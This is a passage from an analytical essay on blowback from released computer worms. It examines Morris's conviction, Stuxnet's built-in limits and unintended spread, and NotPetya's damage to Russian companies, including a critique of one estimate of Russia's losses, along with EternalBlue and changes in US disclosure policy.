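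A grand jury indicted Morris in July 1989 (Markoff, 1989, *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network*). A trial jury found him guilty in January 1990, and the FBI counts him as the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that he had not intended to cause any loss, but the Second Circuit ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without permission.

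That ruling ought to make the law a better deterrent than fear of blowback. An author who misjudges how fast a worm will spread still knows that it will enter other people's computers, and under the ruling, intending that entry and causing a loss are enough for a conviction.

There is little sign that Morris's conviction deterred others, and Spafford judged its effect "minimal, at best". He wrote in 2003 that new viruses had appeared about once a month in 1988 and that companies were now receiving reports of more than ten new malicious programs a day. Over those 15 years, courts had convicted fewer than a dozen people of crimes involving such programs. Investigations were difficult and expensive, and some countries had no law to apply. The Philippines could not prosecute the creator of ILOVEYOU, which spread around the world in 2000, because writing it had not been a crime there.

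His figures cannot show whether the conviction deterred people, because many more people could now write malicious software. Far more were online, and Spafford notes that writing it took much less skill than in 1988. Without the conviction, there might have been even more malicious software.

*Virus Writers* (2009), a repost of a paper written when high-profile arrests were still new, describes a cycle in which virus writers grow out of the activity and new ones take their places. The newcomers may never have heard of the last trial, which suggests that a single trial would have little lasting effect. The cycle also makes it hard to tell whether punishment made a writer stop. Morris became a professor at MIT and never released another worm, as far as anyone knows, but he might have stopped without being punished.

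Heavier sentences do not seem to have deterred Kamkar. In January 2005, nine months before he released his worm, a federal judge in Seattle sentenced a teenager to 18 months in prison for spreading a version of Blaster. Kamkar may not have thought of a prank on a social network as the same kind of offence, but he pleaded guilty to a felony in 2007 and received probation and community service. Sarah Gordon, who studied virus writers for the security company Symantec, said in an interview excerpted in OODA Loop's *Don't Let Your Babies Grow Up to Be Hackers* (2003) that they often fail to grasp the consequences of their actions "for themselves or others". If she is right, the threat of prison is weak for the same reason as the fear of blowback, because both depend on the virus writer thinking ahead.

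## Stuxnet: a worm built with limits

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran, had built-in limits on where it could do damage and how long it could spread. Its builders had government money and copies of their target's machinery to test on, while Robert Morris and Samy Kamkar had released their worms with little more than a guess about how they would spread. Sanger (2012) attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a New York Times article based on interviews with unnamed officials. The Washington Post did the same that week, according to Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012). Neither government has officially confirmed it.

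### How Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges

Natanz enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges of an old model that often broke. Stuxnet changed the instructions on the small Siemens industrial computers that controlled the valves and motors. The earliest known version, which somebody submitted to a malware scanning service in November 2007, closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges.

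Versions from June 2009 onward attacked the motors instead. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013), a specialist in industrial control system security, analyzes both attacks. He explains that the later one drove the centrifuges from their normal 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a standstill and then sped them up again, which risked breaking the rotors each time they passed through certain speeds.

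Stuxnet's builders seem to have wanted the centrifuges to wear out early rather than all fail at once. Langner found that the valve attack monitored the centrifuges and stopped before the gas inside turned solid. Solidified gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges together and revealed the sabotage to the Iranians. During the attack, the control room's screens repeated 21 seconds of normal readings.

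The computers at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so a person had to carry the worm in. The builders infected computers at Iranian engineering firms whose staff were likely to work at the plant. Zetter, in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World’s First Digital Weapon*, describes those employees as unwitting carriers who would bring the worm inside on USB drives.

### The limits in the code

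The builders have never explained their limits, so their purposes have to be inferred from the code. Most of the details come from Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, a study by the American security company:

- The payload, the part of the worm that did the damage, acted only on a plant that matched the target. The later versions looked for a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 devices that set motor speeds, from either of two manufacturers, one in Finland and one in Tehran. They then recorded the motors' speeds for nearly two weeks before interfering. This kept the worm from damaging other factories that used Siemens equipment.
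- A copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, and an infected computer put the worm on new drives for only 21 days. Both rules slowed the spread and made it less likely that a stranger would notice the worm.
- The worm stopped infecting computers after 24 June 2012, so it would not circulate for years after it had served its purpose. The earliest version had an end date of 4 July 2009.
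- The worm left a computer alone if it found a certain number stored in the Windows settings. Symantec thinks this may have been a "do not infect" marker, which the builders could have used to protect their own machines.

If Symantec is right about the marker, it protected only the weapon's owner, like vaccinating troops before a germ attack.

Like Morris's check for existing copies, the rule about USB drives could not contain a program that kept multiplying. It limited how many computers each drive could infect, but not how many drives could carry the worm. If every infected computer passed the worm to just one drive, and that drive infected three more computers, the number of new infections would triple each round. Starting from one computer, the tenth round alone would add 59,049. The rule also didn't apply when the worm spread across an office network.

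### Why later versions spread more freely

The 2007 version was far better confined. According to *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, it spread only inside the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. A computer without Siemens' engineering software couldn't be infected, so the worm would seldom have reached anyone other than those engineers.

The June 2009 version had five more ways to spread, including ordinary USB drives and shared network folders. The March 2010 version also used a Windows flaw that let the worm run as soon as someone viewed the contents of an infected drive.

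McDonald and colleagues take the change as a sign that the first version had not fully met its builders' goals. Langner suggests that the builders had lost contact with the people who used to carry the worm into the plant, or that contractors they could not reach had installed the motor controls. He adds that a widely spreading worm might find secret nuclear sites. In each of these explanations, the builders gave up some control over the spread to improve their chance of hitting the target.

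Stuxnet's developers kept some control over its spread. The worm moved only between computers that shared a network or exchanged USB drives. Langner found that, unlike many worms, it never attacked random internet addresses. But contractors at Natanz had other clients, and those clients had other contractors, some of whom connected to distant offices over the internet. The worm could therefore cross continents through trusted connections.

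The freer spread also led to the worm's discovery. In June 2010 a small security firm in Belarus found it while investigating why some computers in Iran kept crashing.

### How far it spread and what harm it did

By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries. About 60 per cent were in Iran, leaving some 40,000 elsewhere. The count covered only computers that could contact the worm's control servers, so the true number was higher. *Stuxnet* (2014), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, puts it in the hundreds of thousands.

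Despite this spillover, the limit on the payload worked, and the worm did little harm outside Iran. There are no confirmed cases of damaged machinery in other countries, and Kaspersky wrote that the worm caused no visible damage to home and office computers. Companies still had to find and remove it. The American oil company Chevron told the Wall Street Journal in 2012 that it had found Stuxnet on its network two years earlier but had suffered no damage. This was a very mild form of blowback, in which an American weapon reached an American company.

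### Did the worm escape from Natanz?

The officials who spoke to Sanger described the spread as an accident. In their account, an error in a new version let the worm jump from the centrifuges' controls to an engineer's computer at Natanz. When the engineer later connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect that it had left the plant and began copying itself around the world.

In the summer of 2010, CIA director Leon Panetta and two other officials told President Barack Obama that the worm had escaped from the plant. One of them said they thought the Israelis had modified the code. Vice President Joe Biden was furious and said the Israelis "went too far". Obama asked whether the worm could do damage outside the plant and got only hedged answers. "Should we shut this thing down?" he asked. His advisers could not tell him how much Iran had learned about the worm, but they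 had evidence that it was still disrupting the plant. Obama ordered the attacks to continue.

Langner says Sanger's account of the escape cannot be true. An infected controller held only the payload, not the code that copied the worm to other computers, so the worm could not have spread from the controller to a laptop. This rules out the route Sanger described, but an engineer could still have picked up the worm from another Windows computer at Natanz and carried it out.

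The worm's own records are better evidence. Each copy stored a list of the computers it had passed through, starting with the first. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and traced about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Symantec's Liam O Murchu concluded that all the infections began outside Natanz, according to *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014).

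Kaspersky named the five organisations, with varying confidence, and tracked the most widespread version of the worm. That version started in March 2010 at Behpajooh, an engineering firm in Isfahan. On 24 April it reached another organisation, most likely Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which had a vast number of computers and dealt with dozens of other companies. By July it had infected companies in Russia and Belarus. According to Symantec, this version accounted for 69 per cent of the infections the company traced.

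These records cover only about an eighth of the infections Symantec had counted by September 2010. They also do not rule out an escape from Natanz, since a copy that entered the plant and came out again would still list an outside firm as its starting point. But the infection at the steelworks explains the global spread without any escape, and this explanation fits the code better than Sanger's version.

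The officials were also probably wrong about the timing. They told Sanger that another version had knocked out almost 1,000 centrifuges within a week of the meeting. D'Ascanio (2015) reprints, in a Red Cross teaching case, a study by the Institute for Science and International Security that dates the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges to late 2009 or early 2010. Zetter also writes that international inspectors noticed an unprecedented rate of failures in January 2010. If these dates are right, the worm had done most of its known damage before the White House meeting.

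Sanger's account of the meeting could still be right, since the officials there would remember what Obama asked better than they understood the code. They may also have found it easier to blame a mistake or an ally than to say that the worm's design had made it likely to spread widely.

Researchers still disagree about whether the builders intended the spread. Kaspersky blames errors or design flaws and concludes that the attackers "lost control of the worm". Symantec thinks they may have regarded the extra infections as necessary to reach the target. Langner points out that the worm sent its builders the name and internet address of each infected computer, and concludes that they expected the spread, accepted it and were eager to monitor it. His argument is persuasive about the programmers, though they may have expected hundreds of infections rather than 100,000. It doesn't show that anyone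 had told the president the worm would spread.

Obama's order may also have changed less than it seemed to. Langner argues that the builders had no technical way to call off the attack, because nothing in the worm could disable the malicious code once it was on a controller. They might have been able to remove the worm from some Windows computers, since it had a removal routine and could receive new instructions. But in August 2010 Iran blocked the worm's connections to the control servers. After that, the builders could stop sending new versions but could not control the copies already inside Iran.

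### A confined payload and an unconfined spread

Stuxnet's builders used the second kind of restraint, building a version that the developer can confine, but they applied it fully only to the payload. They limited the damage to one plant but loosened their control over the worm's spread, because a worm that stayed where they put it might never have reached Natanz.

The builders may have confined the payload for fear of hurting others or themselves, but they also needed secrecy. If a factory in Germany had broken down mysteriously, investigators would have looked for the cause. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack. Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, offered a third explanation in a 2012 Smithsonian magazine interview, saying that the limits looked like the work of Washington lawyers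 trying to minimise collateral damage.

Secrecy cannot fully explain the worm's limits, because the builders seem to have cared less about it over time. Langner thinks the versions from 2009 onward were much easier to detect than the first, yet the builders kept the check for a matching plant. But they may have needed that check anyway, since commands written for two makes of motor controller would have been useless on most others. The end date is better evidence that they worried about the spread itself, because the date did not help the sabotage.

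There is clearer evidence of what Obama feared. According to Sanger, he repeatedly told his aides that if the United States acknowledged using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers could use this to justify their own attacks. He also warned them about the risks of overusing such weapons. Sanger adds that no country's infrastructure depended more on computers than America's. L, the developer's own loss in a disaster, was therefore potentially very large. Yet Obama authorised the attacks from his first months in office, and he continued them in 2010 without a firm answer about damage elsewhere.

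Obama continued the operation because he also feared what would happen if it failed. He told aides that there would then be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work, and Israel might bomb Iran's nuclear sites and start a regional war. The worm's expected benefit, B, therefore included preventing that war, just as Haig had counted the lives that gas might save at Loos. Fear of the consequences probably helped shape the weapon, and it made Obama ask whether to stop, but it did not stop him.

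### Exposure and copying

Once researchers had the worm, they could study everything in it. Microsoft patched the Windows flaws Stuxnet had used, including four that had been unpatched when the worm exploited them, so attackers could no longer rely on them. The investigation also drew attention to the operation, although the code did not prove who was responsible. The builders may not have minded the exposure much. Langner notes that officials readily boasted about the operation to Sanger, and suggests that exposure had the advantage of showing the world what American cyberweapons could do.

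Copying could be a more serious form of blowback. Stuxnet's builders had delivered their code to thousands of strangers, so nobody had to steal it, as somebody later stole other American hacking tools. Langner wrote in 2013 that attackers could learn from Stuxnet how to take over industrial controllers, feed operators false readings and enter a guarded site through its contractors. Many of these methods exploit normal features of the equipment rather than mistakes in it, so a software update cannot simply remove them. He also argued that copying would be cheaper than the original work. Stuxnet's builders had needed a mock-up of a secret plant, but an attacker who was less particular about the target could choose a power station with standard equipment and would not have to hide.

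Stuxnet's code has continued to circulate. In July 2026, WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) still described it as a blueprint that bad actors could follow. Two months later, Amir's *How the mighty have fallen* (2026) reported that a reconstruction of the source code had appeared in public, possibly made with the help of AI. The reconstruction is probably more useful for study than for attack, because the Windows flaws Stuxnet exploited were fixed long ago and its payload was built for one plant.

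There is less evidence that anyone has reused Stuxnet in a serious attack. Criminals quickly began using the USB drive flaw that Stuxnet exploited, but they did not depend entirely on Stuxnet for it. Symantec found that an unrelated malicious program had used it in 2008. A security magazine had also published another flaw that Stuxnet exploited, in Windows' printing software, in April 2009.

Attackers have since targeted other industrial systems. They cut power to part of Kyiv in 2016 and tampered with the safety controls of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Investigators found that both attacks used software written for the purpose, not pieces of Stuxnet. The attackers may well have learned from Stuxnet's example, but other governments were already interested in such attacks, and it is impossible to say how much Stuxnet hastened them.

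### Iranian cyberattacks after Stuxnet

Iran announced a military cyber unit in 2011, and one of its generals said the military was prepared to fight its enemies online. In June 2012 Sanger could find "scant evidence" that Iran had begun to strike back. But that August, malicious software erased data on about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and American officials blamed Iran. Hackers also flooded American banks' websites with traffic, in a campaign that began in late 2011 and grew much heavier in September 2012. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians with taking part and said they had worked for companies connected to the Revolutionary Guards.

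The best evidence linking the attacks on the banks to Stuxnet comes from the National Security Agency, which Sanger says helped develop the worm. In an April 2013 paper, which The Intercept published in 2015, the agency's analysts wrote that intelligence showed the attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. The analysts had access to intercepted communications and no obvious reason to blame their own side's operations.

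But "Western activities" could include much more than Stuxnet. In 2012 the United States and Europe were also cutting Iran off from oil markets and international banking, which would make banks a natural target. The hackers said they were protesting an anti-Islamic video, although this may have been a cover story. The attack on Aramco had a more recent provocation than Stuxnet, since somebody had erased data on computers in Iran's oil industry in April 2012. The NSA analysts thought Iran had learned from that attack. Pro-government Iranian hackers had also been active before anyone discovered Stuxnet, during the unrest after the 2009 election.

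In November 2023, hackers whom American agencies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into industrial controllers at several American water utilities. Stuxnet had also targeted industrial controllers, but these hackers didn't need its methods because the utilities' controllers were connected to the internet and still had their default passwords. The attack came a month after war broke out in Gaza, and the hackers left a message saying that Israeli-made equipment was a legal target.

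Stuxnet was therefore probably one of several reasons for the attacks of 2012 and 2013, but it has little visible connection with those of 2023. The earlier attacks were retaliation rather than blowback, and Iran might have retaliated just as strongly against a worm that had never left Natanz. But Iran had to know it had been attacked before it could retaliate. Its engineers had spent months replacing broken centrifuges without finding the cause, and outsiders discovered the worm because it spread to other computers.

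## NotPetya: a worm that returned to Russia

On 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, a worm called NotPetya began destroying data on computers at Ukrainian banks, newspapers and electricity companies. The American and British governments say that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, released it. Within hours it had reached companies on several continents, including Russia's largest oil producer, and the White House later put the worldwide damage at $10 billion. NotPetya's developers let it destroy files on almost any Windows computer it could enter, whereas Stuxnet's had limited their payload to one kind of plant.

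### How the worm left Ukraine

*United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), a US Department of Justice indictment of six GRU officers, gives the fullest official account of the release. The officers belonged to Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm and which had already caused two power cuts in Ukraine. According to the prosecutors, from April 2017 the officers hid code in updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that companies used to file their taxes. On 27 June they used this code to deliver the worm for a little over three hours. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for unlocking them, but the officers could not have recovered the files even if a victim had paid the $300 ransom.

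*NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), reports that about a million businesses, or 80 per cent of those in Ukraine, used M.E.Doc. The worm spread from computers running M.E.Doc to others on the same network, partly by stealing passwords and partly by using EternalBlue, a tool taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

NotPetya spread through private connections between networks and did not search the open internet for new victims. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, who profiled the attack for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, explain that it reached companies without M.E.Doc through these connections. Stuxnet had crossed borders in much the same way.

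The Danish shipping company Maersk had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. Its global network had few internal barriers, so the worm spread from the Ukrainian office to the rest of the company and paralysed 17 of its 76 ports. Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The only surviving copy of the data that staff needed to restore the network was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office. Without that copy, the recovery might have taken much longer.

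The worm reached Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, through another organisation's network about two hours after the release began. For about a week, hospital staff lost access to surgery, cardiology and radiology systems. Other large victims included the American drug company Merck and TNT Express, a European delivery firm owned by the American company FedEx.

In Russia, the worm reached the oil company Rosneft, the state-controlled bank Sberbank, the medical testing company Invitro and the consumer lender Home Credit. Steinberg and colleagues also list the gas company Gazprom. Rosneft kept producing oil, but Home Credit had to temporarily stop serving customers. When Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018, the Kremlin's spokesman called the charge groundless and pointed to the Russian companies among the victims.

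### Did the GRU expect the worm to spread?

One view is that the GRU meant to hit only Ukraine and lost control. Tom Johansmeyer, who studies the economic cost of cyberattacks, takes this view in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*. The unit's earlier destructive attacks on Ukraine had stayed there, so its officers may have assumed this one would too.

But the officers knew a good deal about their first victims. *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), by the security company ESET, shows that the hidden code in the altered updates collected the registration number that every organisation doing business in Ukraine must have. The attackers could use these numbers to identify exactly which companies they had entered, and the prosecutors say they looked some of them up. In Vice's *NotPetya Ushered In a New Era of Malware*, the security researcher Roel Schouwenberg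 argues that people with this much access must have known that foreign companies were exposed. He adds that there is no sign they tried to limit the attack to Ukrainian ones.

This is good evidence that the GRU knew it would hit foreign companies' offices in Ukraine, but weaker evidence that it foresaw the rest of the damage, because a list of first victims does not show which other networks those victims' networks connect to. An officer could have known that Maersk had an office in Odessa without knowing that a worm could spread from there to a container port on another continent. Still, the GRU had spent months inside Ukrainian networks, and experienced intruders would have known that large companies link their offices. The indictment accuses the officers of designing the worm to spread to connected networks and of acting regardless of the consequences for innocent parties. No court has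 tested those accusations, because Russia has not handed over any of the six officers.

Other writers think Russia wanted foreign companies to suffer. Steinberg and colleagues read the attack as punishment for Ukrainian businesses and for foreigners willing to trade with them, and Schouwenberg suggests it worked as a kind of economic sanction. Two days after the attack, Ukrainian police instead suggested that it was a distraction, according to Fortune's *Police suggest Petya ransomware attack was a distraction* (2017). In the same article, Oleg Derevianko, a Ukrainian security executive, wondered why some computers on infected networks had stayed online and what the attackers might have left on them. If the destruction was cover for planting spying software, the GRU had no need for it to spread around the world.

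None of these theories convincingly explains why Russia would attack Rosneft. Russian victims helped the Kremlin deny responsibility, but a few small companies would have been enough for that. The GRU probably accepted or even wanted the harm to foreign companies in Ukraine. More likely, the GRU overlooked the risk to Russia or thought it too small to matter. Sberbank still owned a bank in Ukraine at the time, which was an obvious sign that Russian companies were exposed too.

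The prosecutors say several of the officers celebrated the attack. They do not say whether the officers had heard by then that it had hit Rosneft, although the company announced the same day that it had been the target of a powerful cyberattack. No internal GRU document about the risk has become public, so it is not publicly known whether the officers feared blowback before they released the worm.

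### How much Russia lost

Russia has not published a figure for its losses. Johansmeyer estimated them in a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, a research group on unconventional conflict, and arrived at about $245 million of the $10 billion worldwide. He worked from the losses of Western companies in three steps:

1. Maersk lost about 1 per cent of its 2017 revenue, and Merck about 0.65 per cent after insurance. If Rosneft and Sberbank had lost revenue at those rates, their combined loss would have been between $880 million and $1.4 billion.
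2. Both Russian companies kept operating normally, so Johansmeyer took 20 per cent of the lower figure, or about $180 million.
3. By his count, Merck, Maersk, FedEx and the French building materials company Saint-Gobain suffered 73.5 per cent of the $4.9 billion in losses that he could trace worldwide. He assumed that Rosneft and Sberbank had suffered the same share of Russia's losses, and 180 ÷ 0.735 gives $245 million.

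The 20 per cent figure in the second step is the weakest part of the estimate. Johansmeyer admits that any choice would seem arbitrary, and says he wanted a figure high enough that nobody could accuse him of understating the loss. But he also wanted the result to be small compared with the $1.85 billion that Russia reportedly lost to all cyberattacks in 2017. This makes his argument partly circular, because he later uses the result to conclude that the loss was small.

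The treatment of Merck also lowers the estimate. Johansmeyer counts Merck's loss as 0.65 per cent of revenue because insurers paid for most of the damage, although he puts the loss before insurance at about 5 per cent. The lower figure is right for Merck's shareholders, but he was trying to measure the loss to a whole country, and insurance only moves a loss to somebody else. Other figures for Merck vary widely. According to the indictment, a large American drug company, presumably Merck, spent more than $500 million on response and recovery, while Steinberg and colleagues give $870 million.

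In the third step, Johansmeyer gives the four Western companies' combined loss as $3.6 billion and says he has already shown this. But the $3.6 billion earlier in the article is a different total, which includes Ukraine's entire loss and leaves out Maersk and FedEx. The four companies' true share may still be close to 73.5 per cent, but he has not shown that it is.

Johansmeyer also estimates that there were about 20 Russian victims. The security company Group-IB had counted 80 victims in Russia and Ukraine together, and he assigns three-quarters of them to Ukraine. That implies about 60 Ukrainian victims, but Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* reports that Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000. This large error does not affect the $245 million, because he uses the number of victims only to divide the last $65 million among the smaller Russian companies.

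The total is much more sensitive to his other choices. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest of the method the same.

| Change to the method | Estimated Russian loss |
|---|---|
| No change | $245 million |
| Start from $1.4 billion instead of $880 million | $380 million |
| Take 50 per cent instead of 20 per cent | $600 million |
| Apply Merck's loss before insurance, 5 per cent of revenue | $1.9 billion |

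The last figure is too high to believe, because it exceeds the reported total for all cyberattacks on Russia that year, including WannaCry and Bad Rabbit, two other worms that hit Russia hard. Still, the table shows that the method can produce almost any answer from a few hundred million dollars upward.

Johansmeyer tested his $245 million estimate by tripling it to $735 million. Even this would be only 0.047 per cent of Russia's GDP. The true loss would have to be about 13 times his estimate to reach 0.2 per cent, which some insurance scholars use as the threshold for a severe event. The $1.85 billion total is a better upper limit than the tripled figure because it does not depend on the arbitrary 20 per cent. If the total is roughly right, NotPetya cost Russia less than 0.12 per cent of GDP. The loss was therefore probably small for the country as a whole, although Johansmeyer's estimate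 is little more than an informed guess.

Johansmeyer is a reinsurance broker in Bermuda who helps insurers pass on large risks, and investors will take on cyber risk more readily if they believe that the losses have a limit. His article also warns against letting a misunderstanding of past attacks limit future ones, and *Small and Unthreatening* (Johansmeyer, 2026) calls on military leaders to make more use of offensive cyber operations. Two of his choices, using the lower end of the range and counting Merck's loss after insurance, push the estimate in the direction he favours, though his interests do not make the arithmetic wrong.

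### Would such a loss change Russian decisions?

Johansmeyer concludes that the damage was too small to change Russia's strategic calculations. He may well be right, but the damage's share of GDP is not enough to show it.

The GRU did not have to pay for Rosneft's computers, so its financial loss may have been close to zero. But Rosneft's chief executive, Igor Sechin, was one of President Vladimir Putin's closest associates. He could have made trouble for the GRU even over a loss too small to show up in national statistics, though nobody outside the Russian government knows whether he did.

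Russia's loss also has to be compared with what it gained. Johansmeyer puts Ukraine's loss at up to $560 million, so by his figures Russia lost about 44 cents for every dollar of damage it did to Ukraine. But Ukraine's economy was much smaller, and he puts its loss at 0.5 per cent of GDP, roughly 30 times Russia's share. A Russian officer might think the attack careless if he compared the losses in dollars, but a success if he compared the strain on each economy. If the GRU also wanted to scare foreign companies out of Ukraine, it would have counted their losses as a gain.

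A more serious difficulty is that Johansmeyer's measure of actual losses leaves out what might have happened, which is what fear depends on. Rosneft kept pumping oil. If the worm had stopped its refineries or Sberbank's payments for a week, Russia would have lost much more, and the officers could not have known beforehand that it wouldn't. Maersk's recovery after the power cut in Ghana shows how much depended on luck. Johansmeyer calls NotPetya the closest anyone has come to a worst case, but it may be a poor guide to how bad an attack could be. A cautious government would plan for a larger loss than it had just suffered.

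He also says that victims outside the conflict made no meaningful public response, and takes this as a sign that the harm was slight. But the United States imposed sanctions in March 2018, and the European Union followed in 2020. Governments can also respond mildly for other reasons, such as to avoid a confrontation with a nuclear power.

### EternalBlue: a stolen tool that harmed its owner's country

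NotPetya also caused blowback for the United States, because it used an exploit stolen from the NSA. The agency had found a flaw in Windows and built EternalBlue to exploit it. Steinberg and colleagues write that the NSA kept the flaw to itself for five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen American hacking tools, and on 14 April 2017 it published EternalBlue. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning, but many organisations had not installed it.

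On 12 May an unknown party released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. The United States and Britain later attributed it to North Korea. Unlike NotPetya, WannaCry attacked computers across the open internet, spreading to as many as 10,000 an hour. It disrupted British hospitals and companies including FedEx, and caused losses of about $4 billion. A British security researcher slowed it within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. Victims paid only about $140,000 in ransom.

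WannaCry also infected many computers in Russia and in China, North Korea's main ally. North Korea had very few computers connected to the internet, so its direct risk of blowback, L in the formula, was small. Most countries would face more danger from releasing a worm.

People disagree about how much EternalBlue contributed to NotPetya. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp say it helped make the worm tremendously infectious. Schouwenberg thinks NotPetya spread mainly through stolen passwords and would have been about as successful without EternalBlue. He suspects that the GRU included it partly to embarrass the NSA, since many reporters then wrote about the agency's failure instead of Russia's attack. He cannot prove the motive, but his technical point is sound, because stolen passwords let the worm enter computers already patched against EternalBlue. WannaCry is the clearer example of blowback from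 EternalBlue because it depended on the tool to spread between organisations.

NSA staff had apparently feared this. Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that colleagues had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The agency kept using it because it produced so much valuable intelligence. The officials spoke after the leak, so they had a reason to present the agency as thoughtful. If their account is accurate, though, the NSA had seen the danger and decided that the benefit outweighed it. Officials also had a reason to think that p, the chance of disaster, was low. The agency kept some flaws on the assumption that "nobody but us" could exploit them, which was no longer true once somebody stole the finished tool.

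### What changed in American policy

The US government already had a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. The Obama administration had strengthened it in 2014, but most of the rules were secret until the White House published them in November 2017, five months after NotPetya. The document named the participating agencies, including civilian ones such as the Treasury and the Department of Commerce, and listed what they must weigh, such as how widely people use the product and how much harm an attacker could do. It also called for annual reports. In December 2019, Congress passed a law requiring reports to its intelligence committees.

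The new rules did not stop the NSA from keeping flaws secret, and they allow exceptions, for example when the government has promised a supplier or foreign partner not to disclose them. Days after WannaCry, senators introduced a bill to write the whole procedure into law, but it did not pass.

The agency has become somewhat more open since then. In January 2020 it reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and, for the first time, let the company credit it publicly. The government later said it had disclosed 39 previously unknown flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. It did not reveal how many it had kept, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials now keep fewer dangerous ones.

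EternalBlue probably sped up these changes, but the White House had begun reviewing the procedure before the theft. Microsoft and members of Congress were also loudly criticising the NSA, and this criticism may have influenced officials as much as the damage did. Either way, the government kept its tools but reviewed them more carefully.

### Russian attacks after 2017

The first attack after NotPetya that the British government attributes to the GRU was no easier to confine, which suggests that NotPetya had not frightened the agency. In October 2017, less than four months after NotPetya, a worm called Bad Rabbit spread from infected news websites. It disrupted the metro in Kyiv and the airport in Odessa, but about two-thirds of its known victims were in Russia, including the news agency Interfax.

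Britain said a year later that the GRU was almost certainly responsible for Bad Rabbit. But American prosecutors left Bad Rabbit out of their charges against the six officers. Its developers may also have been after money, because unlike NotPetya's, they could have unlocked their victims' files. If Britain is right, Bad Rabbit is strong evidence that the loss from NotPetya did not make the GRU careful about Russian victims, at least at first.

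The unit's later operations had clearer boundaries. In February 2018 it attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, after the International Olympic Committee barred Russia from competing under its own flag. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) says this attack disrupted thousands of computers that supported the Games. The software could spread by itself inside a network, but it caused far less damage elsewhere than NotPetya did. In October 2019 the unit defaced about 15,000 websites in Georgia.

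Many people expected another NotPetya when Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) reports that the American cybersecurity agency worried that destructive software would quickly spread to companies around the world.

The most serious spillover came on the first day, from an attack that did not involve a worm. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to a satellite belonging to the American company Viasat. Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026) says the attack disrupted Ukrainian military command at a critical moment. But customers across Europe used the same satellite network. In Germany, the wind turbine maker Enercon lost its connection to about 5,800 turbines. They kept producing electricity automatically, but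 technicians could not monitor or reset them remotely, and the company needed weeks to restore most of the connections.

The modems did not infect each other. The attackers sent them destructive commands through the network's own management system, so they did not have to guess how far the harm would multiply, and they may well have known that many customers were outside Ukraine. They therefore probably accepted the harm to Germany for the sake of a military benefit. Because the attack posed little danger to Russia, it shows that Russia still tolerated spillover in 2022 but not whether Russia feared blowback.

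Russia also used several programs that erase data. A week into the war, Orange Cyberdefense's *War in Ukraine Cyber Observations* (2022) found no indication that the attackers had used the newest of these against any country except Ukraine. Symantec found one of the programs on computers in Lithuania, possibly because contractors for the Ukrainian government had offices in the region. Microsoft wrote in June 2022 that Russia, unlike in 2017, had been careful to confine its destructive software to particular networks inside Ukraine. One of the erasing programs still came with a worm that could copy it across a local network, but it did not cause an international outbreak.

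The same GRU unit has continued to choose specific targets. Expert Insights' *Russian Hackers Impersonate ESET In Phishing Attacks Targeting Ukraine* describes attacks in 2025 on a Ukrainian university and on the country's government, energy, logistics and grain sectors. In October 2022 the unit also hit transport and logistics companies in Ukraine and Poland. In December 2025 Russia damaged equipment at Polish wind and solar farms, though investigators disagree about which of its agencies carried out the attack. In both cases the attackers seem to have picked their Polish victims deliberately rather than hit them through uncontrolled spread.

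### Why Russia has not released another NotPetya

This record is consistent with the GRU having learned to fear blowback, but only from 2018 onward, because Bad Rabbit came after NotPetya had already hit Russian companies. Russian officials have never said that they changed their methods because of what happened to Rosneft or Sberbank, and there are several other possible explanations.

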